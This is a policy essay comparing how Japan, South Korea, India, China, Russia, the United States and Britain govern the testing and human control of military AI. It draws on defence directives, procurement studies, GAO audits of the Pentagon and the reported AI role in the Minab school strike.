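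In *防衛力の変革の方向性②／同志国との連携* (2026), Japan's defence ministry (防衛省) calls unmanned defences urgent because the country has to protect itself with a shrinking population. The ministry budgeted 100.1 billion yen for unmanned equipment in fiscal 2026 and plans to have a layered coastal defence of drones, called SHIELD, during fiscal 2027. It rightly counts keeping personnel out of danger as a safety gain. But drones save the most staff when one person supervises many of them, which is also when that person is least able to catch a mistake by one of them.

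### South Korea: fewer soldiers every year

South Korea has a more severe version of the same problem. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to roughly 450,000 in July 2025, mainly because fewer young men reach conscription age. Delaying military AI adoption would therefore become riskier even if the threat from North Korea did not grow, and an arms control agreement could remove only part of the pressure to adopt it.

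South Korea's 2023 defence ministry plan, Defense Innovation 4.0, aims to build forces around AI and to combine crewed and uncrewed equipment. It expects to move from remote control to partial autonomy and then to autonomy. Remote control moves soldiers out of danger but does little to reduce the number needed, because each vehicle still needs an operator. Most of the reduction comes at the later stages, when one soldier can oversee several machines.

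Moving in stages can be a good safety measure. Engineers can record how often an operator overrules a remotely controlled vehicle, and keep it from acting alone if the figure stays high. This works only if the army uses test results to decide when a system moves to the next stage. If it bases that decision on the number of available recruits, it will reach the third stage on schedule with whatever evidence it has by then.

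South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts AI used solely for defence or national security. Such exemptions are common, and civilian rules would fit a missile defence system poorly. But as a result, the law's duties for developers of high-impact civilian AI, such as risk management and human oversight, don't protect soldiers or civilians from military systems. The defence ministry has to create equivalent duties itself, although it is also the organisation that most needs military AI.

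### India: criteria for trustworthy AI

In October 2024, India's defence ministry launched the Evaluating Trustworthy AI (ETAI) framework for the armed forces. It gives developers and evaluators common criteria under five headings: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

Robustness is especially useful in a military list because a system that is reliable on a test range can still fail when an enemy feeds it false data. Evaluators therefore have to attack the system as well as measure its performance. Privacy is a less usual heading, and neither NATO nor the Pentagon made it a separate principle. Human control is missing from India's five headings, although an evaluator could examine it under safety. Japan's list puts human judgment first and reliability third. It is therefore a more natural place to raise a lack of human control, while India's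 list is a more natural place to record technical errors, such as a model misidentifying trucks.

Evaluation criteria limit what enters service only if a contract or regulation requires systems to meet them. Otherwise, a company that spends six months on evaluation may lose the order to one that doesn't. India's *Technology Perspective and Capability Roadmap*, published in September 2025, lists the equipment the armed forces expect to want over about fifteen years, including systems that use AI, so that firms can start developing it early. Firms invest in what the ministry is likely to buy, so if it attached the ETAI criteria to the items in the roadmap, they could build testing into their designs from the start, when faults are cheapest to fix and a failed evaluation doesn't delay equipment that troops are waiting for.

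## What do China and Russia publish about the safety of military AI?

In their publications on military AI, Chinese diplomats call on all countries to show restraint and keep weapons under human control, while Chinese planners tell the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to adopt AI faster. Neither group explains what the PLA should do when commanders want a system before testing is finished. Russian diplomats also accept human control, but they define autonomous weapons so narrowly that the definition probably excludes most of the drones flying over Ukraine.

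### What is "intelligentisation"?

Chinese military writers divide modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation brings in advanced machinery, informatisation connects it through networks and data, and intelligentisation (智能化) adds AI and related technologies throughout the forces. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Bresnick (2024) notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on how it would fight an "intelligentised" war, and that definitions of the term remain deliberately vague. Testers therefore have no standard to check against when the PLA is ordered to speed up intelligentisation.

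The idea spread through Chinese planning texts within a few years. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan that included AI for command decisions, war games and military equipment. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that October that the PLA should intelligentise faster. The 2019 defence white paper says, in its official English version, that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Under the five-year plan for 2021–25, the military was to "accelerate integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", in CSET's translation.

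Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, argued that China should hurry because intelligentisation was a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve", as a driver passes a faster car at a bend. The argument suits a country that is behind, because a new technology might let China skip some of the long work of matching American ships and aircraft. Hegseth also concludes that his country should hurry, but he reasons from an American lead.

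China's legislature adopted the five-year plan for 2026–30 in March 2026. The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan prioritises the move to intelligentised warfare and emphasises AI and autonomous systems. K. Tristan Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, the fullest analysis, compares the defence chapters with those of the two previous plans and uses his own translations of the main phrases. Tang finds that unmanned and intelligent warfare, data resources and an "intelligentized military system" all appear for the first time under Xi. None of the new items he lists concerns the testing of AI. That is weak evidence of neglect, since a national plan has little room for test procedures, but it does show which aspects of military AI the leadership thought worth including.

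The planners also want better "green channels" to bring advanced civilian technology into the forces. Like Britain's fast procurement lane, these don't necessarily shorten testing. Tang's history suggests that the main obstacle has been getting civilian companies accepted as suppliers. The army's newspaper complained of slow progress in 2019, and officials were still simplifying the procedures for certifying firms in 2025. Tang also takes the repetition of old goals as a sign that earlier reforms fell short, so the PLA may not be moving as fast as its planners ask.

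### What China tells other governments

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's position on military AI in *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), written for a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. It updated that position for the UN in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). In November 2025 the government released a white paper on arms control that has a section on military AI, and the ministry publishes an official English version. The wording changed slightly over this period.

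| | December 2021 | April 2025 | November 2025, AI section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Countries should not seek "absolute military advantage" | The same | No "AI arms race"; the older phrase is absent |
| Human control | Weapons under human control, with efforts to let people suspend them "at any time" | Weapons under human control | Weapons under human control, "to prevent unauthorized actions" |
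| Testing | Better assessment, and no "premature use" of technologies with serious consequences | Testing and assessment according to risk | A quality control system and a risk response mechanism |

Both later texts omit the 2021 paper's most concrete safeguard, the ability to suspend a weapon at any time. They also omit its warning against premature use, the closest Chinese diplomats came to ranking safety above speed. China has not withdrawn either statement, and both later texts refer readers to the 2021 paper. But a foreign negotiator who wanted to hold China to either statement would have to cite that paper.

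The idea of testing by risk was new in 2025 and could be the most useful of the three proposals on testing. It resembles the first step of Japan's guideline. The Chinese diplomats write that "we should promote the establishment" of such a system, which suggests that they don't think a satisfactory one exists. They also want risk measures that do not hinder innovation, but they don't say what should happen when a measure does hinder it.

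All three papers are easier to comply with than they first appear. The 2021 paper mostly lists things that "countries need to" do, so it contains few promises about China in particular. A ban on "absolute" advantage still allows a large relative one. Human control applies to "relevant weapon systems", which the diplomats don't define, and a program that recommends targets to an officer isn't obviously a weapon system. Such a program would still come under the general principle that humans bear final responsibility, but that principle rules out as little here as it does in Japan.

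Chinese diplomats had already defined lethal autonomous weapons narrowly in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on them. The paper listed five characteristics, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it kills indiscriminately. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little by renouncing it.

The white paper's new phrase "to prevent unauthorized actions" may make the promise of human control more credible. The Communist Party insists on commanding the army itself, and a weapon that attacks without orders threatens that command as well as civilians. China therefore has a reason of its own to keep weapons under control, whatever foreigners think. This reason applies less to accuracy, because a weapon can operate within its orders and still misidentify a fishing boat as a patrol boat.

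One sentence of the white paper combines the two kinds of Chinese text. The government writes that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", and that it instead "advances its military intelligence", which in context almost certainly means intelligentisation rather than spying. The government says it will set the pace according to its own security needs and conditions, and also "global military revolution trends", which depend on what other countries build. A state that keeps up with global trends in weapons is doing much of what people usually mean by racing, even if it sincerely regards its own programme as defensive. Jervis described this situation.

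Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* says the Chinese government writes white papers for both domestic and foreign readers. The arms control paper is available in full in English, but China's first white paper on national security, published in May 2025, came with only a short English abstract. Foreigners who rely on translations can therefore read more about what China proposes for the world than about how it describes its own security.

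### What does the PLA ask companies to build?

Procurement documents are a useful check on both kinds of text, because the army has to describe what it wants clearly enough for a company to make an offer. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find these requests in a larger set of procurement documents, then translated them with a language model. They read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese text. The study concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and leaves most robots and vehicles for later work.

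The army wanted AI in all these areas. One request was for software to predict political events, another for a system to match intelligence from several sources automatically to a target's location, and a third for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests were aimed at American strengths, particularly those for ways to detect ships and submarines and to counter satellites. Others were for tools to surveil individuals or to make and detect deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound).

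Many of the contracts were small and gave the supplier only three to six months. This is shorter than the six to nine months of Britain's Taskforce RAID, but it doesn't prove that the PLA skips tests. Probasco and colleagues think many of the requests were for prototypes or trial purchases, and found none for a major weapon system. Prototypes are meant to reveal faults during testing, so the danger comes if a unit likes one and keeps using it after the trial. Many requests also require the bidder to have been in business for at least three years. That protects the PLA from some unreliable companies, but it also keeps out newcomers and is little evidence that the software works.

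According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA hopes that software that helps commanders decide will make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its own officers. Such software could help a poorly trained officer avoid an obvious mistake, but it also creates a problem for human control. Diplomats present human judgment as the safeguard against faulty software, yet the army is buying the software partly because it doubts its officers' judgment. Officers who follow a bad recommendation can blame the software, but they will have a lot to explain if they wrongly reject a good one. They will therefore probably overrule the system less often than they should, even though every decision formally remains theirs.

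The request for controlling 80 aircraft raises a more practical problem, because nobody can stop an aircraft by radio while an enemy is jamming the link. Designers can make an aircraft turn back or land when it loses contact, which would fit the 2021 position on suspension reasonably well. But an enemy could then stop the whole attack with a jammer, so commanders have a strong reason to ask for aircraft that continue the attack without contact.

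The study excludes classified documents and doesn't count the requests by task, so it doesn't show what share concerned testing. The researchers have no information on how well the systems performed or whether the PLA adopted them. The original documents are no longer online, and the researchers withhold references to them because the documents are sensitive, so the quotations are hard for others to check.

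A companion study from CSET shows that the PLA did award many contracts. It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years and identifies 1,560 winning organisations, an average of fewer than two awards each. Having so many suppliers gives the PLA many ideas to choose from, but it also makes common test standards more important, because software from hundreds of companies may eventually have to work together.

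News reports about finished Chinese systems are even harder to interpret. Grantland and colleagues list AI-coordinated swarms of drones and "robot wolves", and an autonomous combat vehicle, revealed in 2025 by the state-owned manufacturer Norinco, that uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Citing a Brookings report, they add that outsiders cannot judge with high confidence how mature such weapons are. None of these systems has been used in a war, and a successful demonstration is poor evidence of reliability.

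### What do Chinese specialists worry about?

Bresnick studied articles that Chinese defence specialists wrote for one another. He read 130 articles on military AI from a Chinese academic database, all published from 2020 to 2022, and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of these, staff in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Over three quarters appeared in journals run by the army, the defence industry or other parts of the state.

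Many of the specialists doubted that current AI was reliable enough for war. They wrote that nobody can fully explain how it reaches its answers, that it cannot tell combatants from civilians, and that an enemy can fool it with small changes. Some feared that unreliable weapons could start or escalate a war between great powers. As Bresnick notes, the Pentagon expressed much the same concerns in its 2020 principles.

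Chinese writers also worried about data. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data of its own, and exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of battle. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still keeps some of its data on paper.

The specialists' complaints about testing go further than anything in the diplomatic papers. They wrote that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, that the tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that the PLA lacks common standards for them. Several wanted manufacturers, network suppliers and users to test each part separately before connecting it to the rest. A drone would have to pass alone and then again in a swarm. Others proposed standard datasets for evaluating AI in missiles, which would at least let the army compare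 two products fairly.

Some authors recommended giving drones more autonomy to cope with jammed communications. This gives up some human control, so it is hard to reconcile with the diplomats' position. Other authors preferred to improve the networks.

Bresnick selected the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they aren't evidence of how common such doubts are. Six of his seven pairs of search terms began with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, which probably brought in more people who think about escalation. He also counted some recommendations as signs of a weakness, reasoning that authors may avoid criticising the PLA directly. That is sensible, but an engineer may recommend better sensors only to get funding for them. Many of the authors had no access to secret programmes, and all of them wrote before the past four years of progress in AI. Some of their technical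 complaints, such as AI's inability to reason about abstract ideas, now look dated. The complaints about combat data and test standards are probably still more relevant, since a more capable model doesn't supply either.

### Are the calls for restraint sincere?

One view is that China's diplomatic language is mainly tactical. Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijng’s proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from an Indian think tank, interprets the 2021 paper as an effort to make China look like a responsible international player. China has a clear motive, since most of the specialists in Bresnick's study thought the United States was ahead in military AI, and a rule against seeking absolute advantage restricts the leader more than the follower. The arms control white paper also criticises an unnamed "certain country", which can only be the United States, for its Golden Dome missile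 defence, so China was plainly using the paper to gain a political advantage as well as to propose rules.

Chinese officials may instead be worried about unreliable AI and mean at least part of what they write. The diplomatic papers don't show which explanation is right, because a worried government would ask the leader to slow down, and so would a cynical one that was behind. The journal articles are better evidence because they were written for Chinese colleagues. There was little to gain from impressing foreigners, and describing the army's weaknesses carried some professional risk. The white paper hints at similar concerns when it mentions the "necessity to establish a quality control system", which is an odd phrase if the government believed it already had a good one.

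So the doubts are probably real, at least among specialists, but they are weak evidence that the PLA will hold back. The same authors mostly favoured developing the technology, because they saw it as China's best chance of defeating a stronger opponent, and they treated unreliability as an engineering problem. They only occasionally concluded that the PLA should be cautious about using AI at all. An official who shares their doubts might order another round of prototypes, which is consistent with the thousands of small requests that CSET found.

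The two views are compatible. Diplomats can use the language of restraint to pressure Washington while engineers in Changsha or Beijing worry that their target recognition doesn't work. Evidence that these worries limit the PLA would be an enforced rule, such as a required test score or an officer's power to reject a system, or a weapon that arrived late because it failed testing. None of the three diplomatic papers describes any of these, and China's separate safety framework for civilian AI was not written to govern weapons. The PLA may well have secret internal rules. Until it publishes some of them, foreign governments have better evidence that Chinese experts understand the risks than that anyone in the PLA can refuse a commander who wants to take them.

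### Russia: a narrow definition and a wartime army

In March 2023 Russian diplomats gave the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons their defence ministry's concept for developing and using weapons with AI. In their papers for the group, they accept that people should keep control of such weapons and be able to intervene or switch them off. They also suggest testing the weapons in realistic conditions and limiting the types of target, where the weapons operate and for how long. As written, this list is more practical than China's. However, the diplomats insist that each government should choose its own methods of control and that direct control by an operator is only one of them.

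Russia's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon weakens the list considerably. It covers only systems that are fully autonomous, work without any involvement by an operator, and are not munitions. Many of the attack drones in Ukraine destroy themselves when they hit their targets, so Russia could classify them as munitions. A drone that a soldier launches towards a chosen area also involves an operator in some sense. Russia could therefore develop much of the autonomy that worries other governments without admitting that it owned an autonomous weapon.

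Russian diplomats argue that automation can spare civilians by making strikes more accurate. This could be true of a well-tested system attacking a clearly identifiable target, but an accurate strike won't necessarily spare civilians if the information about the target is wrong.

According to Grantland and colleagues, Russian forces in Ukraine have moved towards separate programs for particular battlefield tasks, instead of one large command network of the Western kind. Glaz extracts coordinates from a drone's video, Groza works out the range and firing data for artillery, and ZOV Maps shows units their own positions. For example, a drone crew sees a vehicle, Glaz locates it, and Groza calculates how the gunners should aim. People still take part at each stage, but if the crew mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, the later calculations will still help the gunners hit the ambulance. Some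 of this software may contain little AI, since armies have used computers to aim artillery for decades.

By 2025 Russia was also collecting battlefield data on a large scale, including video, strike results and the performance of individual operators. This is a form of evaluation and can reveal common faults quickly, but its value for safety depends on what units record. If they record only whether a shell landed on its coordinates, a strike on an ambulance would count as a success, and a model trained on those data may learn to find similar targets.

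Russia is under more pressure to hurry than China because it is losing soldiers now. Grantland and colleagues cite an estimate that drone operations account for 70–80% of casualties in the war in Ukraine, and report that Russian officials have admitted being about one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in integrating drones with command systems. Skipping a test is easiest to justify in such a war, but civilians are also most likely to be harmed if the untested system fails.

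Some Russian drones may already do more than help people aim. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The claim has some weight because Ukrainian engineers can examine captured wreckage, but Ukraine also benefits when other countries see Russian weapons as dangerous. Wreckage also does not show how often the drone picks the wrong target, or what tests it passed before Russia used it. If the description is correct, Russia could still argue that using the V2U follows its stated policy, because the soldiers who launch the drone choose the area and the time.

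## What testing do the rules require, and is it done?

Of the states compared here, the United States and Britain publish the most detailed rules on testing military AI. The main American directive is strict but covers only weapons. The British one covers most military AI, including targeting and personnel software, but lets project teams adjust its requirements. Auditors found in 2026 that the Pentagon had left almost half of its responsible AI plan unfinished and had cut the office that independently checks weapons tests. Much less evidence is available on whether British units follow their rules.

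### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Developers must design both kinds so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't specify what levels are appropriate, so a commander's decision to send a weapon into a defined area may be enough.

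Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area for enemy radar vehicles and attacks any it finds. The project would go through four steps, with a legal review before development and another before use.

1. Before formal development, three senior leaders must approve the project: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
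2. Engineers check the hardware and software, and testers try the drone in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It has to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator.
3. Before troops receive the drone, senior leaders review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.
4. After later changes, engineers must test again to make sure that the safety features still work.

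The directive sets no maximum error rate. Reviewers decide what is good enough, whether a drone misidentifies one vehicle in 50 or one in 5,000. One of those reviewers, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, is also responsible for spreading AI quickly through the department.

Some weapons, including supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden missile attacks, are exempt from the senior reviews but not from the testing. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need, but can't waive the legal review. Because the directive is a department rule, not an act of Congress, the Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive other parts of it.

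The directive also does little to limit software that only recommends targets, because such software isn't itself a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for expanding the definition of a weapon system to cover the whole kill chain. That would close the largest gap in the directive, but it could also require three busy senior Pentagon officials to review many ordinary programs. A lower-level review for targeting software would be more practical.

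Another gap arises when a weapon can operate more autonomously than troops are told to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the armed forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous although they can already operate fully autonomously. Only doctrine and policy prevent their fully autonomous use, and a commander under pressure can change an instruction much faster than engineers can test a mode that nobody expected to use.

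### Has the directive changed since January 2026?

As far as is publicly known, the January 2023 version is still in force. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed it as the latest version. On 5 June, Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a new text without publicising it. Congress should know which, because the defence law for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

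Yearly reviews could make the directive stricter or looser. The last rewrite changed its strictness little. Breaking Defense reported that it expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to help officials through the process, but no major new limits. Hegseth's January memorandum gives the drafters a reason to shorten the directive's reviews, while Trump's demand for controllable AI in his June memorandum gives them a reason to keep its tests.

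### JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) sets Britain's rules. They cover software that recognises objects in surveillance images, language models used in personnel work, and programs that suggest courses of action to commanders. They exempt search engines, and also common office tools when their output poses little risk. A British program that recommends targets therefore clearly needs a review, whereas whether a Japanese one does depends on how officials read Japan's guideline.

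Each use of AI gets a risk rating based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project, and the riskiest projects can go to ministers. Novel or contentious uses get special attention, as does AI that contributes to physical attacks.

The ministry bases approval on "residual risk", the risk that remains if all precautions work as intended. That assumption is reasonable for a mechanical lock but less so for a tired officer. Suppose a program makes 20 bad recommendations in every 1,000 and the project team expects officers to catch nine out of ten, so that two get through. If officers in a real war are so rushed that they catch only half, ten get through, five times as many as the approving official accepted. The rating is therefore reliable only if there is good evidence that the human check works at wartime speed.

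**Evidence over a system's life.** At the start, the team must get legal advice and assess ethical risks. If it rates the risk as major or higher, it should also record why it chose AI over existing technology. It then defines the conditions in which the system will operate and sets performance targets. It must show that the system meets those targets, with a level of confidence proportionate to the harm a failure could do. Designers must also limit the system's behaviour, for instance to a certain area, period or function, and test how it responds to inputs it wasn't designed for. When the ministry buys a civilian robot, testers must check whether it performs worse under military conditions, including deliberate attacks.

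The rules require testing partly because engineers often can't explain an AI system's individual decisions. Officials accept this limit and call testing "critically important" because it can still show how a system performs overall. That reasoning is sensible for a program that classifies thousands of similar images, but it works less well for a planning tool whose advice matters most in a crisis unlike any of the test cases.

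If a system in service behaves outside acceptable limits, it "must be taken out of use" until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Few statements in the published texts put safety before operational need so clearly. Elsewhere the same officials accept that ethical risks may "require trade-offs with operational effectiveness", and ask only that the responsible officer make sure these are identified and managed.

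Each main branch of the ministry, such as the Army or the Royal Air Force, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Managers of medium- and high-risk projects must inform this officer. When a system passes between organisations, for example from developers to a front-line unit, the officer taking over must understand and accept the risk. Each branch's board also sends the ministry's second most senior civil servant a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

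The British equivalent of a waiver is "tailoring", which lets a team adapt a requirement it cannot meet. Unlike a team with one of Hegseth's waivers, the British team must assess and manage the added risk. However, the passage on tailoring names no official who has to agree, so a project manager under time pressure may decide that compliance is impossible.

JSP 936 requires staff to clearly label documents and images they used AI to produce. Thomas reported in November 2026 that the ministry does not centrally track AI use in policy documents. This isn't necessarily a breach, because low-risk office tools are exempt and the rule requires only a label, not a register. But without central tracking, the ministry can't easily check that staff apply the label.

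### What did the October 2026 audit find?

The best evidence on American practice comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon has carried out its own responsible AI policy. The 2022 pathway divided that policy into 64 tasks. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of them were still incomplete in April 2026, almost four years later. The division in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

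The auditors reviewed documents, interviewed officials and surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) says one project was designed to see through camouflage.

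EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the most detail on the answers:

- Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's responsible AI tenets.
- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know.
- Six said that their office had identified operational risks, and four said that it had not.

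The three who didn't know about monitoring are the most worrying, but all the answers describe plans and paperwork, not how often the systems made mistakes. A project with perfect paperwork could work badly, and one that met no responsible AI requirement could still have passed hard technical tests under another rule. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the real total was higher, so the survey covers fewer than 3% of them, and GAO warns that the findings can't be generalised.

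Some of the problems were practical. The Marine Corps respondent said that the responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where many weapons projects are developed. The Air Force respondent said that companies revealed too little about the data and algorithms in their models.

Most of this predates Hegseth's January strategy. The survey ended in August 2025, five months before he signed it. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department stopped meeting in late 2024, while Biden was still president, and met again only in August 2025. Its staff blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The Pentagon had promised safety under earlier leaders but hadn't assigned enough people to deliver it.

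The new leadership is making recovery less likely, though. The AI office told GAO that it probably won't fill its empty posts while it is being reorganised. The department agreed by email to GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but both were still open when GAO published them. Staffing matters more than the charter, because even a council with clear rules needs people to follow up on its decisions.

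### Cuts to the operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, while DOT&E approves the test plans, watches the tests and reports to Congress. DOT&E is useful because it is independent of the people who want the weapon.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate any function not required by law and to cut its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines the effects. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the main figures, from which the last row below is calculated.

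| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 ordered, 45 by September 2025 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 3.8 |

The workload per post rose by about 80% even though the list became shorter, and Hegseth had also ended the office's contractor support. Some programmes left the list for good reasons, such as finished testing or cancellation. But the remaining staff told auditors that they had to cover weapons outside their expertise and that there were gaps in electronic warfare. Those gaps are serious for AI because jamming is a main reason for making drones autonomous.

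DOT&E also lost nearly all its senior civilian executives. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites GAO's finding that these executives had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes. A junior official may find the same fault but will have more trouble persuading a general to delay a weapon because of it.

In February 2026 the office covered only 15 of about 110 projects on a streamlined purchasing route for prototypes and rapid fielding. Staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid tests that the law requires for major programmes.

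Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year and said the cuts would improve "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". In November 2025 he defended his wider reforms by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that buying faster may waste money but gives troops better equipment sooner. This works if the added risk is financial, but if a weapon has an undetected fault, the soldier bears the risk instead of the buyer. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO concluded the cuts make "undocumented shortfalls" more likely. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault because of the cuts.

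### How does faster purchasing affect testing?

Faster purchasing affects both what the armed forces can test and how long they have to test it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviewed 13 AI purchases in depth, four of them by the Pentagon. Some agencies bought a product, while others bought a service, in which the supplier continuously provides the model and its outputs. A service is quick to start and stays up to date, but the supplier may be able to change the model after the customer has tested it.

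Contracts can solve much of this problem. A ministry can require notice before each change, the right to stay on a version that has passed its tests, and enough access to run its own tests. These terms are easiest to obtain before signing, so an office with only a few weeks to close a deal is likely to leave some out. Officials at all five agencies in the GAO study said early testing and continuous evaluation were difficult. The Pentagon also had no policy requiring buyers to record what they learned from earlier contracts, including which test requirements had worked, but it agreed to introduce one.

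Outsiders can't easily check the results. Most federal agencies must publish a list of their uses of AI, but the Pentagon is exempt. GAO chose its four cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it is to trace a mistake to AI. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), American forces used Maven, which the company Palantir built, to help strike over 1,000 targets within a day. A strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press accounts based on information from US officials, the causes were old intelligence, warnings that nobody acted on, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

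Those explanations assign different roles to the software:

| Possible cause | Role of the AI | What might have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| An old record listed the school as a military site | It passed on a human error, perhaps faster | A rule on how recent target data must be |
| A model misread recent images | It made the error | Reliability tests that include schools |
| Officers ignored warnings or trusted a recommendation too much | It may have been right or wrong | Trials with officers working at wartime speed |

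Outdated data led armed forces to hit the wrong targets long before modern AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on old maps and databases. An accurate model would not have helped, because a program that correctly finds the building at a given location will still miss a change in its use unless someone updates the data.

The pace of the attack suggests hurried review but doesn't prove it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many officers work at the same time, and planners often prepare targets months before a war. The pace matters less than how long someone spent checking this target and how old the information was, and neither is public.

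Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an interest in that answer, while officials who would rather blame software than their own staff have an interest in the opposite one. The Pentagon hasn't published its findings, so the lack of public evidence doesn't clear the software. To determine whether it was at fault, investigators would need records of the data that Maven used, what it recommended, any warnings it showed, and who approved the strike. The Pentagon's 2020 principle of traceability was meant to ensure that such records exist. Until they are public, the Minab strike is strong evidence that the targeting process as a whole failed, but it tells us little about whether AI caused the failure.

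### Can testing keep up with monthly updates?

Supporters of faster fielding object that the test system was built for tanks and aircraft that stay the same for years. They are right about full trials. If a full trial takes six months and a model changes every month, testers will always be examining a version nobody uses any more. This is a reason to change how testers run tests rather than waiving them, and the existing rules already allow for much of that change. Directive 3000.09 calls for automated software tests after each change wherever feasible.

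Automated testing is fast enough for some tasks. To show with 95% confidence that a program makes a particular error less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 relevant cases with no such error. No army could arrange that many live trials. But if the program classifies ten recorded images per second, testers can run all 30,000 cases in 50 minutes and repeat the test for every update.

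The test also has to measure more than average performance. Suppose an old version misclassifies 200 of 10,000 images and a new one misclassifies only 100. If the set includes 50 ambulances, and the old version mistook one for an army truck while the new version mistakes ten, the update is much more dangerous even though it halves the total errors. A rule that compares only overall performance would approve the update, but a separate pass mark for ambulances would block it.

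Automated tests on recorded images won't show how a tired crew reacts to a wrong suggestion or what an enemy will try next month, and most of the advice a language model could give a commander has no answer key to check it against. Testing these things requires trials with people, which take longer. A ministry can run those trials when a system is new or its task changes, and rely on automated tests for small updates in between, releasing each update to a single unit first.

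GAO recommends a similar approach for weapons in general: involving testers when planners first decide how to buy a system, testing in repeated rounds, collecting users' views throughout, and using digital twins (detailed computer models of a particular piece of equipment). The Pentagon agrees with much of the case for faster testing. It fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

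The main difficulty is that automated testing needs skilled people before it saves any time. They have to collect the ambulance images, keep them away from the developers, build the simulations and decide what counts as a pass. In 2025 DOT&E closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, though it also created new units for cyber and space. The Pentagon has cut the staff who could have made testing faster, which will make it harder to avoid choosing between slow tests and none.

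## What do the strategies say about losing control of AI?

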